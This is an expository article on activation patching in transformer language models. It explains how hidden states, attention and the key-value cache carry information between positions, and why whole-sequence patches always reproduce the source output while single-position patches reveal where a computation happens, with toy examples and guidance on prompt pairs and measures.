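# Activation patching at one token position versus the whole sequence: what a language model must keep to predict the next word

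## How the next word depends on the hidden states of a sentence

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal states of a neural network determine its output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of the numbers it computes, then runs it on a second input and replaces the corresponding numbers with the saved ones. If this shifts the output towards the one from the first input, those numbers help determine the output. The technique is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers usually apply it to language models, which take a text and give every possible next word a probability.

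Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. "Next word" is shorthand for "next token". The model computes a separate internal state for every token of a text and updates it many times before making a prediction. A patching experiment can therefore copy the state of one token, of a few tokens, or of every token in the text. These choices can produce very different results for the same sentence because of how a model passes information from one token to another.

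### Positions and layers

The standard language model design is the decoder-only transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for each component of this design. The model first turns each of the $n$ tokens into a vector of $d$ numbers, the embedding. A stack of $L$ layers with the same structure then updates these vectors. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding. Because each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, researchers also call this running sum the residual stream at position $i$.

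The hidden states form a grid, which *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) draws with one column for each position and one row for each layer. The embeddings are at the bottom and the prediction is at the top right. If each word in the prompt "The Colosseum is in" were a single token, the grid for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the patching literature, would have 4 columns and 48 rows above the embeddings, or 192 hidden states. The model has to predict "Rome" from the top right hidden state.

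Each layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention runs through several heads in parallel. For one head in layer $\ell$, the model multiplies the hidden states of the row below by three trained matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every position:

$$q_i = h_i^{(\ell-1)} W_Q, \qquad k_j = h_j^{(\ell-1)} W_K, \qquad v_j = h_j^{(\ell-1)} W_V$$

Queries, keys and values are shorter vectors, of $d_h$ numbers each. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at position $i$ and at all positions before it, and converts the matches into weights:

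$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad j \le i$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and $a_{ij}$ is the share of position $j$'s value in what position $i$ receives. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the resulting mixture back to $d$ numbers. Every head has its own four matrices, and the model adds the contributions of all heads to the old hidden state:

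$$u_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \Big( \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j \Big) W_O$$

The feed-forward step, also called the MLP, then takes the intermediate vector $u_i^{(\ell)}$ through two more trained matrices, with a fixed non-linear function $g$ between them:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = u_i^{(\ell)} + g\big(u_i^{(\ell)} W_{\text{in}}\big) W_{\text{out}}$$

After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix $W_U$ with one column for each entry of the vocabulary:

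$$p(\text{next word}) = \text{softmax}\big(h_n^{(L)} W_U\big)$$

The product inside the brackets is a list of scores called logits. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores, which gives probabilities. Real models also rescale the vectors before each step, and most current ones rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, so that word order affects the output.

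The only position subscript in the feed-forward equation is $i$, so that step works on each position separately. Only the attention step sums over positions, and its sum stops at $j = i$. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention, and only from left to right. For example, "Colosseum" can influence the states at "is" and "in", but not the state at "The". Because only the final position has access to the whole prompt, it is what *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls the "natural locus" for any computation that needs all of the input.

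The superscripts also show that a head reads earlier positions only at its own depth. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the head cannot read what later layers compute at those positions. Suppose the model works out only in layer 20, at the position of "Colosseum", that the building is in Rome. The position of "in" can receive that result in layer 21 at the earliest. Each transfer to a later token uses up a layer. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) use this limit as the basis for an argument about how models pursue goals over long stretches of text. In a model with 64 layers, a state that first forms at layer 55 can affect only the last nine layers.

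Information can also travel in stages. The state at "is" may receive information from "Colosseum" in one layer, and the state at "in" may receive it from "is" in the next. Some models depend on this relay. According to DeLise and Cromelin, Muse Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026, limits three of every four attention layers to a window of 2,048 tokens, so in those layers information from earlier tokens outside the window can arrive only by relay. A model may therefore hold information in cells at positions other than the token that introduced it, and only an experiment can establish which cells those are.

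### Keys, values and the cache

A hidden state affects later positions only through its keys and values. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) pictures the residual stream as running vertically, up through the layers at one position, and attention as running horizontally, across positions at one layer. During generation, each new word adds a column on the right. The old columns cannot change, because no information flows left, so the model stores their keys and values in the KV cache and computes only the new column.

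In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that the key-value cache of Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, takes up 139,264 bytes per token, against 5,120 bytes for one hidden state. The cache nevertheless holds no information beyond the hidden states, because keys and values are fixed functions of them. Qasim and colleagues recomputed the keys and values without error in six models, except for keys in sliding-window layers, where the computation also needs the token's place in the window. Overwriting a hidden state therefore also changes the keys and values that all higher layers compute at that position, so the cache doesn't need to be patched separately.

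### Copying a state from one run into another

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which differ only in the landmark. The processing that detects that the text is English, or that a place name should follow, is much the same in both runs, so a patch has little effect on it.

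1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and store its hidden states. This is the source run, and its answer is "Paris".
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output. This is the target run, and its answer is "Rome".
3. Repeat the target run up to some layer, say layer 10, and stop there.
4. Overwrite the hidden state at a chosen position with the stored one from the same position and layer of the source run.
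5. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the two unpatched runs.

If the patch is applied at "Colosseum", the model computes that column's keys and values from the Louvre state from layer 11 upwards, so any content that "is" and "in" take from it there concerns the Louvre. But the hidden states of "is" and "in" still contain what they picked up about the Colosseum in the first ten layers, so the patched run mixes two sentences. If the model predicts "Paris", whatever "in" had picked up by layer 10 was not decisive. If it still predicts "Rome", the final position probably already contained enough information to predict it by layer 10, or could get that information from a column that was not patched.

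How much of a row to overwrite is a free choice, and the notation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes it explicit. A patched run is $M(P \mid \Phi)$, where $M$ is the model, $P$ the target prompt and $\Phi$ the list of cells to replace, with their new values. The model computes the grid in the normal order, except that it takes the listed cells from $\Phi$. Within a single layer there are three scopes:

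| Patch | Cells in $\Phi$ | Possible choices with 4 tokens and 48 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-position patch | one position | 192 |
| Multi-position patch | a group of positions, short of all of them | 480 |
| Whole-sequence patch | every position | 48 |

Each patch requires running the model again from the patched layer upwards. Researchers routinely patch every position at every layer, one at a time, because the number of runs is manageable. But a prompt of 100 tokens has about $10^{30}$ possible groups of positions in each layer, too many to test, so the experimenter must pick groups by meaning, for instance all the tokens that make up the name of a landmark.

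Patching one position and patching the whole sequence also reveal different things. A single-position patch leaves the rest of the row of hidden states as the target run computed it, so the result depends on how the model combines the patched state with the others. A whole-sequence patch replaces the entire row, and the model computes every higher row from it, so the model makes the source run's prediction whichever layer is patched. This result does not help locate a computation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes patching all positions as "uninformative", and so patches the residual stream at one position, the last token before the model's choice. But because the result of a whole-sequence patch is known in advance, it is useful for checking the procedure or claims about what a row of hidden states contains.

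Patches can be finer than a whole hidden state. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes patches ranging from the entire residual stream at one position, across all layers, down to a single neuron at one layer and position. Patching a whole hidden state shows the layer and position where the information is, and finer patches show which component put it there.

### Recovery, sufficiency and necessity

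A patch seldom flips the answer cleanly, so the result needs a scale. Let $D$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change that the patch causes by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs. This ratio is the recovery:

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{target}}}$$

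If $D$ is 4 in the source run, −3 in the target run and 2.6 in the patched run, then $R = (2.6 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.8$. A recovery of 0 means the patch left $D$ at its target-run value, and 1 means it moved $D$ all the way to its source-run value. $R$ can also fall outside this range, for example when a patch pushes the model further towards "Rome".

High recovery shows that a state is sufficient, meaning that inserting it produces the source's output. A state is necessary if removing it destroys the output, which is a separate claim. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize".

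A sufficiency test feeds the network two random words and restores one component at a time to the value it has on "Nobel Peace". Restoring the neuron's output makes the network predict "Prize" again. Restoring only the head's output fails because the embedding of "Peace" is still missing, and restoring only that embedding fails because the head's output is missing. A necessity test starts from the intact phrase and damages one component at a time. It shows that the neuron, the head and both embeddings all matter. The neuron alone is sufficient because everything before it feeds into it. Similarly, a hidden state high in its column of the grid contains the results of many cells below it and to its left, so its sufficiency is weak evidence of where the model did the computation.

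Redundancy produces the opposite pattern. If two positions hold the landmark and either one is enough for the answer, inserting either one produces the answer, but removing only one leaves the answer unchanged. An experimenter who tested only necessity, one position at a time, would conclude that neither mattered.

With a pair like the Louvre and the Colosseum, one patch tests both sufficiency and necessity, because inserting the Louvre state also removes the Colosseum state. If the model then predicts "Paris", the Louvre state was sufficient for "Paris" in that context, and the Colosseum state was necessary for "Rome". If the model predicts neither city, the result supports only the necessity of the Colosseum state, and only weakly, because a vector that doesn't fit the context can disrupt the model's computation for reasons unrelated to landmarks.

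### Where the technique comes from

The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics older than the transformer, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis would estimate how much of the outcome is due to the drug itself and how much to the aspirin.

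In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) give the components of a language model the role that aspirin has in the medical example. In their example, GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of that increase came through a particular neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. Setting the neuron this way is also a patch, with "The man said that" as the source run. This experiment is impossible in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but researchers can run a model on the same sentence as often as they like.

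A second line of work began with hypotheses about algorithms. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues imagine a network that adds three numbers, and ask whether it first computes the sum of the first two at some internal location. They run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the state at that location with the state from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the answer to either problem. They call this swap an interchange intervention and credit it to a paper that Geiger, Richardson and Potts had published a year earlier. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gave interchange interventions a general formal definition.

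Geiger and colleagues also explain why a swap is better evidence than a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from hidden states. They construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no part in the output, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. Showing that requires an intervention, such as a swap.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to whole hidden states at every layer and token position, and called it causal tracing. They take a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right answer is "Seattle". Instead of using a second landmark, they add random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name until the model tends to lose the answer. Then they restore one hidden state at a time to its original value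 and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. They expected the strong effects they found in the last layers at the end of the prompt, but not those in the middle layers at the last token of the landmark's name. Many authors now treat "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "activation patching" as near synonyms. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) classifies work in the field by the kind of component that serves as the mediator, the role aspirin plays in Pearl's example.

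For the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, the equations determine the results at the edges of the grid. In the bottom row, the prompts differ at one position, so copying that embedding turns the target run into the source run and gives a recovery of exactly 1, while copying any other embedding gives 0. In the top row, the prediction uses only the final position, so a patch there gives 1 and a patch at any earlier position gives 0. Nanda observes the same about a pair of prompts with the names John and Mary, and adds that the interesting part is what lies between. The landmark's identity might move to the final position within a layer or two, pass through the position of "is", or arrive in parts through many heads. Its original column might also keep holding it long after that copy stops affecting the prediction. Which cells of the grid must hold the right content for the model to predict the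 next word correctly?

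## What replacing the whole sequence proves

All the cells in any one row of the grid are together enough to determine the model's next-word prediction, so we know in advance what patching the whole sequence will do. This follows from the transformer's equations alone.

### The proof

Call the source run's hidden states $s_i^{(\ell)}$ and the patched run's hidden states $\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}$, and suppose the patch replaces all $n$ positions after layer $k$. The claim is that the two runs agree from there upwards:

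$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = s_i^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for every position } i \text{ and every layer } \ell \ge k$$

The proof is by induction over layers. The claim is true at layer $k$ because the patch has just written those states. Now suppose it is true at some layer $\ell$. Layer $\ell+1$ computes its queries, keys and values by multiplying the hidden states of row $\ell$ by its trained matrices. The hidden states and matrices are the same as in the source run, so the queries, keys and values are too. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, and the weights and values determine the mixtures, so these also match the source run. The feed-forward step then produces the same output at each position, so row $\ell+1$ agrees as well.

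Repeating this step up to layer $L$ makes the last rows equal. The model then multiplies the same final-position vector by the same $W_U$, so every token in the vocabulary, not just "Paris" and "Rome", gets the probability it had in the source run.

Qasim and colleagues state the result as a proposition that covers every row from the embeddings to the last layer. The argument doesn't depend on what the matrices contain, so a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing about landmarks, would also reproduce its source run exactly.

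The induction assumes that each layer reads only the row directly below it. Some designs save memory by letting a layer reuse keys and values from a much lower layer. In such a model, a patch between the two layers would leave some of the target's keys and values in use, so the experimenter would have to replace those too. Qasim and colleagues leave these designs for future work.

### The test on two small models

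Qasim and colleagues also ran the experiment. Their source prompt was "What is the capital of Australia?" and their target prompt was "What language is spoken in France?". They replaced the target's hidden states with the source's at one layer, let the model finish, and repeated this for all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M and all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, two small open models. To compare the patched output $p$ with the source output $q$ they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over all words $w$ in the vocabulary:

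$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It was exactly zero in all 54 cases, and the answer was "Canberra" at every layer.

They take this as confirmation that the hidden states are the model's complete state. The architecture already guarantees this, so the experiment could have failed only through a coding mistake or rounding, for example if the patched run added the same numbers in a different order.

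The result therefore can't show which layers or positions produce the answer. Somewhere in its layers the model gets from "capital" and "Australia" to "Canberra", but it gives the same answer whether the patch is below or above that point. If the patch is below it, the remaining layers work out the answer again, and if the patch is above it, the patched activations already contain the answer. The experiment also can't distinguish between positions, because it replaces all of them at once.

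The exact reconstruction of keys and values is an identity of the same kind. Qasim and colleagues also had six models generate 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once recomputing the whole text at every step. The tokens were identical, but recomputing took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

The reconstruction doesn't extend to the keys in sliding-window layers, which make up 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3-4B. Qasim and colleagues evaluated this model with recomputed keys and values instead of its cache. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday situations continue, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance. The hidden states were right, but the code left out the position information and the limits on attention that these layers also need for the identity to hold.

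### What a known answer is good for

Patching code can go wrong without producing an error message, as *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) documents. The code was meant to copy hidden states from a run with the correct answer into a run with an incorrect one, layer by layer. One of the models tested, StableLM-2, has its layers in a different place in the software, so the code mistakenly copied nearly finished states in at every layer. Recovery came out above 1 and about the same in all layers, which a reader could have mistaken for a finding about the model.

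A whole-sequence patch is a good test for code that inserts states at the wrong layer. If the code inserts states from a late layer at layer 5, the remaining layers process them a second time, and the output will almost certainly differ from the source's. The output will also almost certainly differ if the code saves the states after layer 9 and inserts them after layer 10, because the patched run then skips layer 10.

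Other mistakes pass the test. If the code makes the same layer-numbering error when saving and inserting states, recovery is still 1, because that is the correct result at every layer. A program that ignored the target prompt and ran the source prompt would also pass. It would fail a second check, in which the experimenter patches an early position after the last layer. The prediction doesn't use that state, so recovery there must be 0.

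### A whole row of vectors

Qasim and colleagues recompute keys and values from "a single residual vector per token", so the sufficient state is a set of $n$ vectors, one for each position. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in Gemma 3-4B, this set contains 2.56 million numbers, and the hidden state at the final position accounts for 2,560 of them.

*AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, explicitly writes the saved state as a matrix with one row for every token so far. The method saves this matrix at a few chosen layers, deletes the keys and values, and later rebuilds them by running the model upwards from the saved matrices. This works because attention needs a key and a value from every earlier token, and the matrix has a row for each. With only the vector at one position, the model could not compute even the next layer there. Li and colleagues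 rebuilt the keys and values exactly in 12 models from six families, including Gemma 3, for which they also saved the sliding-window information.

A saved matrix can be used to rebuild the keys and values only of the layers above it. In an eight-layer example, Li and colleagues save one matrix at the bottom and one halfway up. The upper one is enough to rebuild the keys and values of the top four layers, but the bottom four need the lower one. For patching, the proof therefore covers only one prediction. Suppose a whole-sequence patch after layer 10 makes the model answer "Canberra", and the model then continues the text. The new word starts a new column at the bottom of the grid, and in the first ten layers that column reads the keys and values of the French question, which the patch did not change. The words after "Canberra" can therefore differ from those of the source run. To rule this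 out, the experimenter has to replace the keys and values of the lower layers as well.

### Two other patches with a known result

After the last layer, the hidden state at the final position is enough by itself to predict the next word. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this fact as a check on Mamba-130M, a model that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Patching the state after the last layer, at the position where the answer is read, gave a recovery of 1.000 in all four training runs. When the patch was made one layer earlier, full recovery was not guaranteed, because the last layer still had to combine the patched state with the target's history. Recovery was then 97.5% on a task called Parity and 98.4% on one called Dyck-2.

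In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) changed one word in short stories about family relations. They note both this fact and its counterpart at the bottom of the grid, where restoring that word's embedding must also restore the prediction perfectly.

The other patch runs along columns of the grid. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave models lists of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. They then swapped the two labels throughout the list, which reverses the right answer. In Qwen3-4B, the swap lowered the log-probability of the original answer relative to the other label by 7.18 nats (natural-log units), which divides the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1,300.

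Gao and Gao then ran the original prompt but replaced the keys and values at the label tokens, in every layer, with those from the exchanged prompt. The effect was again −7.18 nats. In SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the patch also matched the full exchange, at −5.55 and −4.92 nats. They prove that any transformer must behave this way, so the match is not evidence that the label tokens hold the information that decides the answer.

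Let $D$ be the set of positions at which the two prompts have different tokens. We show by induction that every position outside $D$ has the source run's hidden state in every layer. This is true in the bottom row because equal tokens have equal embeddings. Suppose it is true in row $\ell$. In the next layer, a position outside $D$ computes its query from the same hidden state as in the source run. The keys and values it reads from other positions outside $D$ also match the source run's, and those from positions in $D$ match because the patch put them there. The layer therefore computes the same new hidden state as in the source run. If the final position is outside $D$, the prediction is the source run's.

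The hidden states at the label tokens can stay wrong, because they affect later positions only through keys and values. Gao and Gao credit a reviewer with pointing out the identity and checking it on random transformers. They conclude that the exact match verifies only their code.

For the landmark prompts, the corresponding patch would replace the keys and values at "Colosseum" in all 48 layers. The columns of "is" and "in" would then never receive anything about the Colosseum, so the model would have to produce the same output as for the Louvre. Replacing the hidden state at "Colosseum" after layer 10 does not guarantee this, because ten layers of attention have already passed information from that column to the later ones.

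In all these cases, a patch will always reproduce the source's output if every route from a differing token to the prediction passes through something the patch replaced. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda say that restoring a cross-section of a circuit, the set of components that carry out a task, is enough to restore a behaviour.

By the same rule, some patches that cover only part of the sequence are also uninformative. In the landmark prompts, the state at "The" is the same in both runs, because later words can't affect it. Patching "Colosseum", "is" and "in" together therefore has the same effect as patching all four positions, and gives a recovery of 1 in every layer. Even a single-position patch can be uninformative. If the prompts are "He moved to New" and "He moved to Los", and each word is one token, they differ only at the final position, so patching that position gives a recovery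 of 1 in every layer of any transformer.

### A worked example

The difference between the patches is easy to compute in a toy model with three positions and two layers. Each position holds one number. The numbers start as 5, 0 and 0 in the source run and 2, 0 and 0 in the target run. Layer 1 adds the number at position 1 to position 3, and layer 2 adds half of the number at position 1 to position 3. The output is the number at position 3.

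In the source run the row becomes (5, 0, 5) after layer 1 and (5, 0, 7.5) after layer 2. In the target run it becomes (2, 0, 2) and then (2, 0, 3). The outputs are 7.5 and 3, so the gap is 4.5. If the patch replaces position 1 after layer 1, the row changes from (2, 0, 2) to (5, 0, 2), and layer 2 produces 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. The recovery is (4.5 − 3)/4.5 = 0.33. The other entries follow in the same way:

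| Recovery when the patch replaces | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | All positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| after layer 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| after layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column would look the same for any model, but the other columns show how this one works. The number starts at position 1, two thirds of its effect has reached position 3 after the first layer, and the rest arrives in the second. At the end of the source run, position 1 still holds a 5 that a probe could read, but it no longer influences the output.

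After layer 1 the two single-position recoveries add up to 1, but only because this toy model does nothing except add. Suppose layer 2 instead sets position 3 to the product of positions 1 and 3, or to the larger of the two. The recoveries after layer 1 are then:

| What layer 2 does | Position 1 | Position 3 | All positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| adds half of position 1 to position 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
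| multiplies positions 1 and 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |
| takes the larger of positions 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the model that multiplies, the source output is 25 and the target output is 4. Patching either position alone gives 10, less than a third of the way from 4 to 25. In the model that returns the larger number, patching either position alone produces the source output. The three models combine their information in different ways, but patching the whole sequence produces the source output in all of them, so that result doesn't show which way a model uses.

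The first toy model also illustrates the identity of Gao and Gao. If position 3 receives the source's number from position 1 in both layers, the output must be 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. If it receives the source's number only in layer 1, the output is 5 + 1 = 6 and the recovery is 0.67. If it receives it only in layer 2, the recovery is 0.33. Patching only some of the layers therefore measures when position 3 reads the number, which patching all of them cannot do.

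### Patches whose result is open

A patch can be informative only if it leaves a route for the target's information. It can do this by replacing only some of the positions in a row, as long as they don't include every position from the first differing token onwards, or by replacing keys and values in only a band of layers. In SmolLM3, layers 21 to 29 alone accounted for −2.94 of the −5.55 nats that Gao and Gao measured for the full exchange, a share that the architecture doesn't fix in advance.

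A patch can also cover every position if it replaces only one component of a layer. Each layer adds to the old hidden state, so replacing only the attention outputs leaves that state as the target run computed it at every position. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses this distinction in an experiment where Qwen3-4B classifies a goal as short-term or long-term. It patches attention and feed-forward outputs at all 34 positions of a layer at once, obtaining one score for each component, but patches the residual stream only at the last position.

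Finally, the source and target runs can come from models with different weights, such as two checkpoints from the same training run. The induction requires the matrices above the patch to be the same in both runs. If they differ, equal rows can still produce different queries, keys and values in the next layer, so the induction no longer determines the result of a whole-sequence patch. The patch then tests whether the upper layers of one model can use the hidden states that another has computed.

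## Choosing prompt pairs, lining up positions and measuring the effect

Patching one position transfers all the differences between the source and target states there, and only those differences. The choice of prompts therefore determines what an experiment can find.

### What a pair of prompts isolates

Heimersheim and Nanda show that the choice of second prompt affects what patching locates. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation locates where the model stores the language of the text. Patching with a prompt about the Louvre locates where it stores the landmark. Patching between prompts ending in "the city of" and "the country of" locates where it stores which fact about the landmark to recall.

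Small changes can separate properties that are easy to confuse. Take "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and these variants of the prompt change different things:

| Names in the prompt | Answer | What differs from the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John and Mary … John | Mary, named second | (original) |
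| John and Mary … Mary | John, named first | the answer and its place |
| Mary and John … Mary | John, named second | the answer only |
| Mary and John … John | Mary, named first | the place only |
| John and Mary … Alice | none | whether any name repeats |

None of the first four shows how the model determines that a name should come next, because a name should come next in all of them. Nanda adds that such a pair shows where the model stores the identity of the repeated name, but not what the model computes from that identity.

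Researchers must also choose which words to change. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching missed most of the three attention heads known to copy the answer into the output. Almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed the names in the first clause instead. They recommend trying several spans. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a finished hypothesis.

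Instead of using a second prompt, researchers can add noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, as Meng and colleagues did. This works for any prompt but can give different results. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers at the last token of the name. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped names, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, the difference was reversed.

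Their explanation is that noise produces inputs unlike the training data, which disrupts more than the fact being studied. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the answer normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with the roles exchanged, but noise leaves 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the signals that determine where these heads attend gave a recovery of 1.04 after a swap and only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer swapped prompts. Noise is still an option when no comparable word has the same number of tokens, but its strength needs checking, because the model can still find the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

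Swapped pairs also introduce a bias. "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and Nanda estimates that the model's fixed preference for "John" accounts for about 1 logit of a total difference of 3. Running each pair in both directions and averaging the results cancels this preference.

### Which run receives the patch

For the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, swapping source and target only swaps the two cities. The direction matters more when only one prompt, called the clean prompt, produces the behaviour under study. The other is called the corrupted prompt. Inserting clean states into the corrupted run tests whether those states are sufficient for the behaviour, and inserting corrupted states into the clean run tests whether the clean states they replace are necessary for it.

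When components are patched one at a time, the first test misses those that work only together, like the head and the embedding in the "Nobel Peace" network, and the second misses those that can replace each other. Some models also have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup compensates for about 70% of the lost effect, which would make a necessary head look less than a third as important as it is.

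*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses both directions, and calls the score for the second one disruption:

$$\text{Disruption} = \frac{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In a prompt with a deadline, the two scores peaked at different tokens: disruption at the deadline itself, recovery just before the model's choice.

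### Lining up positions

Copying a state from position 5 to position 5 makes sense only if position 5 has the same role in both prompts. The safest way to ensure this is to write pairs with equal token counts. The temporal preference study used 34 tokens in every prompt of its classification task, and kept the 160 of 200 pairs that the model answered correctly.

Prompts that don't align as a whole may still align in parts. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. They moved each name to another option's description and copied states back from the original version by role: name tokens to name tokens, description tokens to description tokens. The descriptions always aligned, but a name aligned only if its replacement had the same number of tokens, which was true of 86% of the name spans. The remaining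 names kept their states from the altered version, which may be one reason patching names, descriptions and the markers before them together restored only about 90% of the score in the early layers. Laya also reads text in both directions, unlike a decoder, so the surrounding text can hold information about the names too.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, use roles to average results over prompts of different lengths. They divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Their method adds up the scores within each span. If scores are added over the whole prompt instead, a component that helps at one position and hurts at another is more likely to have its scores cancel to near zero. In GPT-2 small, ignoring this cancellation changed 17.1% of the connections ranked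 in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the data. Spans solve only the averaging problem, and within each pair the method still subtracts one run's states from the other's, position by position.

Copying states between prompts of different lengths requires a rule for matching their positions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, copies states in order and cuts off the excess. This suits two responses to the same question, but if one prompt has an extra token near the start, every position after it is off by one.

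The temporal preference study uses landmarks in the text instead. Its prompts have section headings such as TASK and ACTION, which serve as anchors, as do the option labels, rewards and times. If a segment runs from $a_{\text{src}}$ to $b_{\text{src}}$ in the source and from $a_{\text{dst}}$ to $b_{\text{dst}}$ in the target, position $p$ goes to

$$p' = a_{\text{dst}} + \frac{p - a_{\text{src}}}{b_{\text{src}} - a_{\text{src}}}\,(b_{\text{dst}} - a_{\text{dst}})$$

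If a segment covers positions 40 to 60 in the source and 38 to 48 in the target, position 50 maps to 43 and position 51 to 43.5. The second value has to be rounded, so some neighbouring source states map to the same target position. The rule also matches text that has no counterpart in the other prompt. In one pair, the clean prompt has 166 tokens and the corrupted one 142, because only the clean prompt contains a 24-token sentence with an eight-month deadline. The rule matches this sentence with part of the ACTION section. Patching there removes the deadline but also inserts states from an unrelated instruction, and either change could affect the answer.

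Because the result of a whole-sequence patch is known in advance, the patch can also test alignment. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports that in models that take audio input, replacing the states at every position of a late layer sometimes moved the answer the wrong way. The paper treats this as further evidence that the decisive information is at the answer position. However, if the inputs have the same length and all the states come from one source run, the transformer's equations guarantee that the patched model produces the source run's output. A shift the wrong way is more likely to mean that the positions did not line up or that the code did not carry out the patch as described.

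Matching states by position is sometimes wrong. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) shuffles the frames of a video, then restores each frame's states from the unshuffled run at the frame's new position.

### Choosing a measure

Recovery can be computed from the logit difference, from the probability of the right answer, or from the divergence between the patched and source outputs. A study can also simply count how often the top answer changes. These measures may rank the same patches differently, as in this made-up model with a vocabulary of three words:

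| Run | Logits of Paris, Rome, London | Recovery by logit difference | Recovery by probability of Paris | Recovery by divergence | Top answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 6, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Paris |
| Target | 2, 6, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rome |
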